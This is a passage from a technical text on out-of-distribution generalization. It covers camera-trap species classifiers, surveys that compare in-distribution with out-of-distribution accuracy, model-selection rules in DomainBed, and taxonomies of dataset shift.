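Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or motion. One camera may take thousands of pictures of the same trees and rocks, so a classifier can learn to recognize the camera from the background, much as the networks in the previous section recognized the hospital.

Recognizing the camera helps a classifier because each site has its own mix of animals. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses images from 546 cameras. On average, the two most common species at a camera accounted for about 71% of its images. A classifier that recognized the camera and always gave its most common species would therefore be right at least 35% of the time on average, without using any information about the animal in the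 image. Recognizing old cameras doesn't help at a new one, and it can mislead the classifier if the new site looks like an old one but has different animals.

According to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), most earlier automatic systems used the same locations for training and testing. Their reported accuracies were therefore in-distribution, and such a shortcut can inflate them.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

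Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much worse classifiers do at new locations. They randomly picked 20 cameras from one region, so that the species would be much the same at all of them. Their dataset, often called Terra Incognita, has 57,868 images, each labelled with one of 15 animal classes or as empty. They divided it as follows:

- **Training and ID test:** ten cameras, with most images from even days used for training and images from odd days for testing.
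- **OOD test:** nine other cameras.
- **OOD validation:** the one remaining camera.

Alternating days between the training and ID test data kept the seasons the same in both. Splitting the data at a single date made the ID test harder, because the vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons.

Beery and colleagues took an Inception-v3 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on whole images and on crops that contained little more than the animal. The error rates in the table exclude empty images. Cameras often take several frames in a burst, so the researchers also scored each burst by the network's most confident prediction.

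| Input | Error at training cameras (ID) | Error at new cameras (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole images, one answer per burst | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Crops | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Crops, one answer per burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The error rate roughly doubled at new cameras in every case. Using all the images from each training camera instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on crops from new cameras by less than 3 points. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference to that accuracy, though Beery and colleagues expected the gap between familiar and new cameras to narrow with many more training cameras.

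### Background, lighting and species mix

A new site can differ in background, lighting, camera angle, and mix of species. Beery and colleagues' results are most informative about the species mix. The overall shares of the species were similar in the ID and OOD test sets, so a change in these shares probably doesn't explain the higher error. But a network could still have learned a shortcut based on the species at each camera, such as associating a particular background with bobcats, even if bobcats are equally common in both test sets.

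The crops help test how much the background contributes to the loss. Cropping halved the gap between ID and OOD error, from 22 points to 11, but a gap in points shrinks anyway as accuracy rises. On the probit scale, the drop was 0.65 for whole images and 0.54 for crops, so most of it remained after cropping. The wider background therefore seems to cause only part of the loss. The test is imperfect because a crop still contains some background, and scaling it to the network's input size also enlarges the animal. Pasting the same animals onto backgrounds from other cameras, as Sagawa and colleagues did with birds, would isolate the background better.

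Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which find animals in a picture, and scored them by mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. They scored about 77 at the training cameras and 70 to 71 at new ones, but the gap was less than a point with one answer per burst of photos. Many of the missed animals were poorly lit, blurred, partly hidden or very small in the picture, and the detectors handled these problems better at familiar cameras. This suggests that lighting and angle matter, but the researchers didn't vary either one separately, so the results don't show how much of the classifiers' loss they cause.

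Animal detection therefore generalizes to new sites better than species classification. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes how current systems use this difference. A general detector, MegaDetector, first finds the animals and discards empty frames, and then a classifier trained for the region identifies the species. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports that classifying images cropped to the animal improves species accuracy, but that new locations remain difficult.

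### Newer models at individual sites

Large pretrained models do very well at some sites and poorly at others. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on biological images and text that can name more than 800,000 species. They gave it cropped images from each of the 546 cameras and a list of the species to expect there, but did not train it on the site's images. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

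Jeon and colleagues gave every species at a site equal weight, so differences in how common the species were can't directly explain this spread. The mix of species still could, since a site with two very different animals is easier to classify than one with several similar ones. The model's average confidence at a camera was only moderately correlated with its accuracy, so a developer couldn't reliably use it to predict where the model would fail.

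Even a single camera's images change over time. At 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled images so far and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 75.8% without fine-tuning. A method that changed fewer weights and corrected for the unequal numbers of each species reached 82.2%. Background and species mix both changed between periods, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Change over time wasn't the only problem, because ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than no fine-tuning at 214 of the 546 cameras when the training data covered every period.

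*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a model that was trained on American images and reached 81.8% accuracy on Canadian images of the same species. It also cites a model by Whytock and colleagues that reached 90% on images from 227 new camera stations in Gabon. The two studies used different species and test procedures, so the figures don't show which model generalizes better.

Researchers still use the Terra Incognita images to test new methods. *WildIng* (2026), for example, combines them with images from the African savanna to study shifts between continents.

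### iWildCam-WILDS and the choice of metric

Miller and colleagues tested the linear trend on iWildCam-WILDS, Koh and colleagues' dataset of wildlife photographs. It has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries, and 182 classes, including "empty".

| Data | Cameras | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| ID validation | The same 243, on other days | 7,314 |
| ID test | The same 243, on other days | 8,154 |
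| OOD validation | 32 others | 14,961 |
| OOD test | 48 others | 42,791 |

Camera and species are strongly linked here too. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Baselines in the Wild* that half of the cameras had fewer than five classes and none had more than 24.

About a third of the images are empty, and many species are rare. A classifier that always answered "empty" would have an accuracy of about 34% but be useless to an ecologist. Koh and colleagues therefore use macro F1 as their main metric. The F1 score of a class is

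F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of images given a label that really belong to that class, and recall is the share of the class's images that receive the label. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The classifier that always answers "empty" would have an F1 of about 51% on that class and zero on the rest, for a macro F1 of about 0.3%.

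Koh and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, with several methods. Group DRO and CORAL treated each camera as a separate group, and label reweighting gave every class equal weight.

| Training method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.7% | 71.6% | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| CORAL | 73.7% | 73.3% | 43.5% | 32.8% |
| Label reweighting | 70.8% | 68.8% | 42.2% | 26.2% |
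| Group DRO | 71.6% | 72.7% | 37.5% | 23.9% |

Moving to new cameras lowered ERM's accuracy by 4 points and its macro F1 by 16. The metric also affects which method looks better. At new cameras, group DRO was 1 point more accurate than ERM, a difference well within the variation between seeds, but its macro F1 was 7 points lower. Four methods are too few to establish a trend, but plots of accuracy and macro F1 for the same models could clearly look different.

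Results also depend on which new cameras are used. ERM's accuracy was 62.7% on the OOD validation cameras, about 9 points lower than on the OOD test cameras, but its macro F1 was 37.4%, 6 points higher. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the mix of classes. The validation cameras had a smaller share of empty images, and macro F1 averages only over the classes present in an evaluation set.

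Choosing a model by its results at some new cameras is therefore unreliable too. Irie and colleagues saved networks at many points during training, then compared the ones with the best accuracy on the validation cameras to the ones with the best macro F1 on those cameras. The networks chosen by accuracy were 2.5 points more accurate on the validation cameras but 0.4 points less accurate on the test cameras.

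### Two trends from one dataset

Miller and colleagues compared ten network architectures with various learning rates, both pretrained on ImageNet and trained from scratch. They plotted macro F1, rather than accuracy, on the probit scale. Pretrained networks followed one line, with an R² of 0.88 across 66 models, and networks trained from scratch followed a different one, with an R² of 0.54 across 63 models. To predict a network's out-of-distribution score from its in-distribution score, a developer therefore also needs to know whether it was pretrained.

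Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains more varied viewpoints than the wildlife training set, which may help networks pretrained on it handle new camera angles. On the satellite images, which are all taken from above, pretrained networks stayed on the same line as the others. This fits their suggestion, but they didn't test it directly.

The R² of 0.54 may understate the strength of the trend among networks trained from scratch, because many classes have ten or fewer test images, which makes macro F1 noisy. By Miller and colleagues' approximation, the F1 score of a class with ten images is uncertain by about 31 points in either direction. The average over 100 such classes would still be uncertain by about 3 points. When the researchers considered only networks trained without weight decay, the error bars of every architecture except AlexNet crossed the fitted line, so some of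 the scatter could be measurement error.

Pretrained networks fine-tuned with weight decay tended to lie above the line for those fine-tuned without it. But the networks with the best scores, both ID and OOD, used no weight decay, so a developer who chose by height above the line would have missed them. For networks trained from scratch, the measurement error was too large to tell whether weight decay mattered.

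### What the first split measured

The early version of iWildCam-WILDS, one of the exceptions in the 2021 experiments, had a much weaker correlation. Both versions tested OOD performance on cameras absent from training. They differed in how they separated the training images from the ID test images:

- **Version 1.0** assigned individual images from the training cameras at random to training or testing.
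- **Version 2.0** assigned whole days at random, so that all the images from one day stayed together.

Because cameras take pictures in bursts, version 1.0 often put one frame of an animal in the training data and an almost identical frame in the ID test data. A network that had memorized the first frame could label the second correctly without learning to recognize the species. The ID score therefore partly measured memorization, which doesn't help a network label photographs from a new camera.

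Near-duplicates of training images in the ID test set can hide a trend between ID and OOD accuracy. Suppose 80% of the ID test images have a near-duplicate in the training data and every network gets these right. Two networks that are right on 50% and 80% of the other images would have ID accuracies of 90% and 96%. The 30-point difference shrinks to 6 points, while the difference in their OOD accuracies can stay the same. On a plot of OOD against ID accuracy, many such networks would bunch together at high ID accuracy and spread out vertically. Miller and colleagues found this pattern among the pretrained networks on version 1.0, where the points formed a nearly vertical line.

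Miller and colleagues' comparison of the two versions wasn't perfectly controlled, because the experiments on version 1.0 also used smaller images, slightly different training settings and no filter for mislabelled frames. But on version 2.0 the filter raised R² by only 0.01 or 0.02, and they are confident that the split was the main cause.

Version 2.0 doesn't remove the problem completely. Empty frames taken by the same camera at the same time of day can look almost identical even on different days. The ID test images also come from the training cameras, so recognizing the background can still raise a network's ID accuracy. The overlapping tissue patches in Camelyon17-WILDS are a similar weakness and may contribute to the scatter there.

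Whether the wildlife photographs show a linear trend can therefore depend on how researchers choose the ID test images, which metric they plot, and whether they mix pretrained networks with others. Before relying on ID scores to choose a model for new sites, a developer should at least check that the ID test images don't come from the same bursts as the training images.

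## Surveys of many models across many datasets

Most of the evidence so far comes from one dataset at a time, often one that researchers chose because they expected trouble. Surveys apply the same procedure to many datasets, so they give a better idea of how common each pattern is. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, compared ID and OOD accuracy on 172 dataset pairs, and found no pair on which OOD accuracy systematically fell as ID accuracy rose. Teney and colleagues replied that such cases do occur, and that earlier studies had missed them because of the models they compared.

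### 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel and colleagues grouped 36 image datasets into ten tasks. The datasets within a task have the same labels but come from different sources, such as photographs and sketches. For most tasks, they fine-tuned networks on one dataset and tested them on each of the others. They used nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, and varied four things:

- the random changes to the training images (three versions)
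- the learning rate and length of training (four combinations)
- the amount of training data (all of it, 100 images per class or 10 per class)
- whether training changed all the weights or only the last layer

They didn't count how often each pattern appeared, but they described the patterns task by task, which allows a rough count.

| Task | Pairs | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SVIRO (rendered car interiors, by car model) | 90 | Nearly all vertical lines |
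| DomainNet (photographs, sketches and other styles) | 30 | Nearly all rising |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 12 | Rising |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 12 | Rising or vertical |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 12 | Rising or vertical |
| Terra Incognita (four camera-trap sites) | 12 | Flat line or no trend |
| Satellite images, wildlife cameras and cell images from WILDS | 3 | Rising |
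| Camelyon17 | 1 | Vertical |

About 45 to 69 of the 172 pairs (26% to 40%) have a rising trend, but more than half of the pairs come from SVIRO. Five of the ten tasks have a rising trend on all or nearly all their pairs, and two more have one on some. The survey is good evidence that a rising trend is far from universal, but the share depends on which datasets were available.

When Wenzel and colleagues weighted every task equally, the rank correlation between ID and OOD error averaged 0.49. No other measure on ID data predicted OOD error better. Accuracy on artificially corrupted ID images came close, at 0.44, but added almost nothing to the prediction once they accounted for ordinary ID accuracy.

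Wenzel and colleagues doubt that a vertical line only means the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If it did, they argue, the same networks should have the best OOD accuracy on every dataset, but the networks' order seemed largely random.

They also checked whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy less well when the shift is harder. They measured difficulty by the share of ID accuracy that models lose on the new data, and found no clear pattern. This is some evidence against Teney and colleagues' proposal that the size of the shift determines the shape of the plot, although lost accuracy is only an indirect measure of size.

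Based on these results, Wenzel and colleagues advised developers who want better OOD accuracy to focus on ID accuracy. They "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". They allowed that such trade-offs may exist, but expected them to be uncommon on test sets not designed to make models fail.

### Retraining the last layer on tissue slides

Teney and colleagues tested this claim on Camelyon17, where the survey had found a vertical line. They started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on the tissue slides with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network from random weights, using ten seeds and each number of epochs (passes through the training data) from one to ten. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models trained by ERM.

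ERM tends to produce similar last layers each time, so these models cover only a small part of what is possible with the same features. To get more variety, Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in sets of 24, adding a term to the loss that penalizes similarity within a set:

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h),

where the sum covers all training images and all pairs of classifiers i and j. Here h is the list of features that the fixed network computes for an image, and gᵢ(h) is the highest class score that classifier i gives it. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) describes how that score would change if each feature changed slightly. The dot product of two gradients is large when both classifiers respond strongly to the same features in the same direction.

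For a linear classifier, the gradient is the vector of weights behind the winning score. Suppose two cow classifiers both give shape and ground a weight of 1. Both gradients are then (1, 1), and their dot product is 2. If one classifier used only shape and the other only ground, the gradients would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dot product would be 0. The extra term therefore favours a set in which different classifiers use different features, while the classification loss still pushes each one to classify correctly. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because this gave a wide range of ID accuracies. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times, producing 24,000 classifiers.

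They then made a separate plot for each of the ten networks. Among the ERM models, the seed for the last layer made little difference, but longer training generally raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The more varied classifiers extended this trend over a much wider range. In some plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

### Why the survey found a vertical line

Teney and colleagues reproduced the survey's result from their own data by keeping only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and putting all ten networks in one plot. The points formed a vertical line, and the falling trends disappeared.

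When researchers plot only the final models, differences between networks can hide smaller changes within each one. Suppose that further training takes one network from 96% ID and 80% OOD accuracy to 97% and 78%, and another from 96% and 60% to 97% and 58%. In both, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. The plot would show only that the final models have the same ID accuracy and differ by 20 percentage points in OOD accuracy.

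The survey's design made such changes hard to find. Its published plots show at most 108 networks for each training dataset (nine architectures, three kinds of image augmentation and four training settings) and omit models in which only the last layer was retrained. Wenzel and colleagues chose the four training settings from a larger search to include the best-performing models. They didn't repeat training with new random seeds or plot accuracy over the course of a run. Teney and colleagues add that different architectures often learn similar things, so using nine of them may provide less variety than expected.

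The evidence from Camelyon17 has weaknesses too. The ERM models for each network differ by only about 2 points in ID accuracy, and Teney and colleagues needed zoomed-in plots to show the falling trend for some networks. The trend is much clearer among the varied classifiers, but few developers would train models that way. These classifiers show that the network's features allow higher OOD accuracy at lower ID accuracy, but they don't show that ordinary tuning would lead to this trade-off.

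Memorization may also explain the decline over epochs. Because the ID validation patches overlap with the training patches, a classifier could raise its ID accuracy by fitting the training slides more closely, which would not help at a new hospital. The decline also appeared on slides from the fourth hospital, so it isn't specific to one test hospital.

Both groups may be right about the comparisons they made. In the survey, a transformer called Deit had average errors of 2.2% ID and 15.6% OOD on Camelyon17, while an architecture called gMLP had 4.1% and 21.4%. This is weak evidence because the OOD figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, but it suggests that a better architecture can improve both scores even if training the last layer for longer improves one and worsens the other. Developers may therefore need different advice for choosing an architecture than for deciding when to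 stop training.

Teney and colleagues also note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 beat both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy of the models in their study by building in knowledge of the task. The trade-off therefore holds among those models but isn't a limit set by the data.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other datasets, without the diversity loss. They trained standard models with ERM and, depending on the dataset, common alternatives such as resampling the data to balance the classes. They ran each method with ten seeds and plotted the model from every epoch.

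| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wild-Time arXiv | Assign abstracts from another period to 172 subject categories | Clearly inverse |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds (worst group) | Clearly inverse |
| CivilComments | Recognize toxic comments (worst group) | Inverse with fine-tuning, barely without |
| Wild-Time Yearbook | Tell men from women in portraits from another period | Mostly positive, slightly inverse at the top |
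| Wild-Time MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | Mostly positive |

The models tested on Wild-Time arXiv were fine-tuned from a very small version of BERT. Those with the highest ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy than others, both across epochs of one run and across methods. ID accuracy varied by about 10 points, so the trend doesn't depend on zooming in on a narrow range.

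The cause could be a spurious feature in the text, but it could also be a change in the mix of subjects between the two periods. Some of the methods deliberately change how readily a model predicts each category. A model adjusted in this way could lose accuracy on the old mix and gain it on the new one, even if it extracted the same information from the abstracts as before.

On Waterbirds, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and also trained linear classifiers on the features of a frozen ResNet-50. In both cases, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, over a range of at least 10 points of ID accuracy. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' comparison of training methods on the same dataset. But the spurious correlation in Waterbirds is artificial, so the result adds little support for the claim that inverse correlations occur in naturally collected data.

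On CivilComments, the result depended on whether BERT was fine-tuned. With a linear classifier on fixed BERT features, nearly the same models had the best ID and OOD scores. With fine-tuning, the two scores usually peaked at different epochs. On Yearbook, OOD accuracy mostly rose with ID accuracy, and only the best models showed a small trade-off. On the hospital records, balancing the classes improved both scores.

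Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on four of the five datasets, but strong ones on only two. Their plots mark the epochs with the best ID and best OOD scores in each run. A gap between these epochs doesn't prove a trade-off, because noise alone would make the epoch chosen for its highest measured OOD accuracy look better than the one chosen by ID accuracy. The downward trend in OOD accuracy as ID accuracy rises, across all the points, is stronger evidence.

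They also looked for inverse correlations in published results. They read experiments by Gokhale and colleagues as showing an inverse correlation on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but a positive correlation on question answering, where the shifts were milder. Some of their other examples are less convincing, such as McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs, which form a vertical spread rather than a falling line.

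### More optimizers and settings

Wenzel and colleagues trained every network with Adam, one of several common optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the weights). Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) compared five optimizers on ten image and text datasets in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They searched a wide range of settings and kept all of the more than 20,000 resulting models, not just the best.

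Plots of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy on the probit scale had three typical shapes. DomainNet gave a straight line. PACS and most of the other image datasets gave a curve that became steeper, so the last gains in ID accuracy came with the largest gains in OOD accuracy. On CivilComments, the curve flattened, and further gains in ID accuracy brought little improvement in OOD accuracy.

The steepening curves may explain some of the vertical lines in the earlier survey. If researchers plot only well-tuned models, they see only the steep end of the curve, which is hard to tell from a vertical line. The two surveys also differ on Terra Incognita. Naganuma and colleagues, who trained on several camera sites at once, found a rising curve, while Wenzel and colleagues, who trained on a single site, found a flat line or no trend. Training on more sites may make ID accuracy a better guide to accuracy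 at a new site, but neither group tested this directly.

Naganuma and colleagues single out only one inverse correlation, on Colored MNIST, which its creators designed to produce one. Adaptive optimizers, which give each weight its own step size, had much higher OOD accuracy on this dataset than non-adaptive ones. The best model trained with RMSProp, an adaptive optimizer, scored 89.3%, compared with 34.0% for plain stochastic gradient descent. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that the models trained with adaptive optimizers memorized the training data and so failed to learn the colours.

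This can't be the whole explanation, because shape alone gives only 75% accuracy on these digits. A model with 89.3% accuracy must also have used colour, reversing the link between colour and label that holds in training. The researchers picked this model by its accuracy on the test data and would have had no other reason to pick it. So high OOD accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the core feature.

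Elsewhere, non-adaptive optimizers usually did better. Naganuma and colleagues made 12 comparisons, counting twice the two datasets on which they tested a second architecture. A non-adaptive optimizer had the best OOD score in ten of them, by 13 points on CivilComments but by less than 1 point in four of the ten.

They also compared Adam with a non-adaptive method at similar ID accuracy, and the non-adaptive method had higher OOD accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases. They grouped models into bins 10 points wide, so small differences in ID accuracy could explain part of this result. If a gap remains after accounting for those differences, a developer would need to know the optimizer as well as the ID accuracy to predict OOD accuracy.

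### Choosing a model without the test distribution

The dispute matters most for model selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how much the selection rule can affect a comparison of training methods. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as drawing styles or camera sites. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, hiding one domain at a time for testing, and chose the settings for each method by three rules:

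- **ID validation.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
- **Leave one domain out.** Train without one of the training domains, test on it, and repeat for each of them. Choose the settings with the highest average, then retrain on all the training domains.
- **Oracle.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain.

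The oracle rule gives a rough idea of what better selection could achieve, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, because a developer wouldn't have access to the test domain. The table gives average OOD accuracy over the seven datasets for four of the methods. MMD, like CORAL, encourages a network to learn features with similar statistics in every training domain. IRM encourages it to learn features for which the same last layer is best in every training domain.

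| Method | ID validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

Among the nine methods, IRM ranked eighth with ID validation and second with the oracle. CORAL ranked first under one selection rule and MMD under the other two. But no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule, so careful ordinary training was about as good as methods designed for new domains.

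IRM ranks high under oracle selection only because of Colored MNIST, where its accuracy was 51.8% with ID validation and 70.2% with the oracle. Without that dataset, its oracle average would be 1.8 points below ERM's. Models that use shape have lower ID accuracy on Colored MNIST, so a developer who selects by ID accuracy would discard the models that IRM is meant to find.

The results for ERM give an idea of how much selection by ID accuracy costs on each dataset.

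| Dataset | ERM, ID validation | ERM, oracle | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 58.5% | 6.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 52.7% | 5.5 |
| PACS | 85.7% | 87.1% | 1.4 |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.8% | 0.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 41.6% | 0.4 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.1% | 0.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.1% | −0.4 |

The loss in accuracy is close to zero on DomainNet and Office-Home, where Wenzel and colleagues found that out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy, and much larger on Terra Incognita, where they found no such trend. The Colored MNIST figures are higher than those for colour-only classifiers in the earlier section because DomainBed uses each of the three colour settings in turn as the test domain, and relying on colour still works in some of them.

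Where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, developers who select models by ID accuracy can't find the one with the best OOD accuracy, however many they train. Selecting models this way also hides the trend. Teney and colleagues give the example of the Spawrious benchmark, whose creators tuned every method for ID accuracy and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All their models had ID accuracies of 98% to 99%, so no trend could have appeared.

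In the survey by Wenzel and colleagues, accuracy on additional labelled OOD datasets from the same task predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did. But in DomainBed, choosing hyperparameters by accuracy on a held-out training domain gave worse results than choosing them by ID validation. ERM's accuracy was 3 points lower, mostly because of Colored MNIST, and without that dataset the gap was about 0.8 points. One difference is that the DomainBed method withholds data from training while comparing hyperparameters, whereas Wenzel and colleagues tested finished models on extra data.

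Other measures might help when a developer has no such data. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested many ERM models on three datasets, each with several domains. Good predictors of OOD accuracy included the uncertainty of a model's predictions and measures related to the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive those predictions are to small changes in the weights. They had no theory of why these measures worked, so a developer would have to check them again on a new kind of shift.

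## Kinds of dataset shift that break the link

Wenzel and colleagues found no clear relation between how hard a shift is and how well in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The kind of shift may matter more. Moving to a new hospital or state can change which inputs occur, how common each label is, or how the label depends on the input.

### Covariate, label and conditional shift

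Let x be an input, y its label, and p a probability distribution. Researchers distinguish three basic kinds of shift:

- **Covariate shift** changes p(x) but not p(y|x). Suppose a cow classifier is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 75% of photographs taken at dusk. If the share of dusk photographs rises from 10% to 50%, its accuracy falls from 93% to 85%, although every photograph still has the same correct label.
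- **Label shift** changes p(y) but not p(x|y). A classifier that is right on 95% of cows and 85% of camels has an accuracy of 90% when the two animals are equally common and 94% when nine in ten are cows.
- **Conditional shift**, also called concept shift, changes p(y|x), so the same input can need a different answer. For example, a job and education that usually bring a high income in one state may not do so in another.

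Even a simple label shift can change the ranking of models. For example, one classifier might be right on 95% of cows and 85% of camels, and a second on 88% of cows and 94% of camels. When the animals are equally common, the first scores 90% and the second 91%. When nine in ten are cows, the first scores 94% and the second 89%.

Conditional shift can be impossible to detect without labels from the new setting. *Explanation Shift* gives an example in which the weights on two inputs are swapped. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. In training, y = 2x₁ + x₂ + noise, and after the shift, y = x₁ + 2x₂ + noise. The inputs, the labels and the old model's predictions each have the same distribution as before, but the model's mean squared error rises from 1 to 3.

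Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that almost all real shifts mix the three kinds in unknown proportions.

### Why a spurious feature can look like a conditional shift

Suppose half the animals are cows, and the ground matches the animal (grass for cows, another surface for the rest) in 90% of the training photographs but only 10% of the new ones. For a model that uses only the ground, the probability that an animal on grass is a cow falls from 90% to 10%, which is a large conditional shift.

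For a model whose input also includes the animal's shape, the change may be only a covariate shift. If shape always identifies the animal, a cow-shaped animal on sand is a cow both before and after the shift. The only difference is that such photographs make up 45% of the data instead of 5%.

If shape is an imperfect guide to the animal, the shift is conditional even for a model that sees both features. Suppose shape indicates the right animal 80% of the time, independently of the ground. A cow-shaped animal on sand then has a 31% chance of being a cow in the training data and a 97% chance in the new data, so the best answer for the same photograph changes.

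*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a shift independently of the model's inputs, as a change in the mechanism that generates one variable from its direct causes. Here the mechanism that places animals on grass or sand changes, while the one that gives cows their shape stays the same. Whether this is a covariate or a conditional shift depends on which features the model receives and how fully they determine the label.

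### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, divided shifts in a different way. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two distributions, such as snow that never appears in training. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label. For features z that don't determine the label, with training distribution p and new distribution q, they defined

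diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz,

where S contains the values of z found in only one distribution and T those found in both. Each measure runs from 0 to 1. If grass and sand are equally common before and after, and the match with the animal falls from 90% to 10%, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If every new photograph shows snow instead, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

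Nobody has a list of such features for real photographs, so Ye and colleagues estimated the two measures as follows:

1. Train a network to tell which of the two distributions an image and its label came from.
2. Take the eight numbers that the network computes for each image as the features z.
3. Estimate how densely the images of each distribution, and of each class within it, fill the space of features.
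4. Assign regions where one of the distributions has almost no images to S and the rest to T, and approximate the integrals by sampling.

They tested the method on versions of Colored MNIST in which colour and label disagree at a rate of 0.1 in the training data and 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 in the test data. The estimated correlation shifts were 0.18, 0.34, 0.48 and 0.67, respectively. The formula applied to colour alone gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the estimates are somewhat low but in the right order.

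The next table sets their estimates for eight datasets beside the trends that other researchers found.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Trend between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 | Rising |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | Nearly always rising |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | Rising or vertical |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | Rising, flat or none, depending on the study |
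| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | Vertical, or falling within one network |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 | Weak among the best models |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | Falling |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | Rising, almost perfectly linear |

The two measures don't predict the trend well. ImageNet-V2 has nearly as much correlation shift as Colored MNIST but one of the cleanest rising lines of any dataset. Noise in the estimate may explain this, since ImageNet-V2 has only 10 images per class, very few for estimating a density in eight dimensions. The Camelyon17 estimate is also unreliable, since it exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1 and has a standard error of 0.80.

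A correlation shift of zero doesn't rule out harm from spurious features. The measure covers only feature values found in both distributions, so when diversity shift is close to 1, there is almost nothing to measure. For example, a network that relies on colour may fail on slides darker than any in the training data, but this counts as diversity shift. The zero for Office-Home is more informative because most of its features occur in both distributions.

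### How the ranking of methods changes

Ye and colleagues designed the measures to compare training methods, not to predict trends. They trained networks with ordinary training (ERM) and 15 alternatives on seven datasets. Four have mainly diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17), and three have mainly correlation shift (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO, which contains images of animals and vehicles in different surroundings). On each dataset, a method scored +1 if its accuracy was above ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it was below by more than that, and 0 otherwise.

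| Method | Total score, diversity shift | Total score, correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| ERM | 0 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 |

No method beat ERM on both kinds of shift, but the scores exaggerate small differences. CORAL gained a point on PACS for being 0.1 percentage points more accurate than ERM, because ERM's standard error there rounded to 0.0. VREx and group DRO scored +1 only because of their results on Colored MNIST, and neither clearly differed from ERM on CelebA or NICO.

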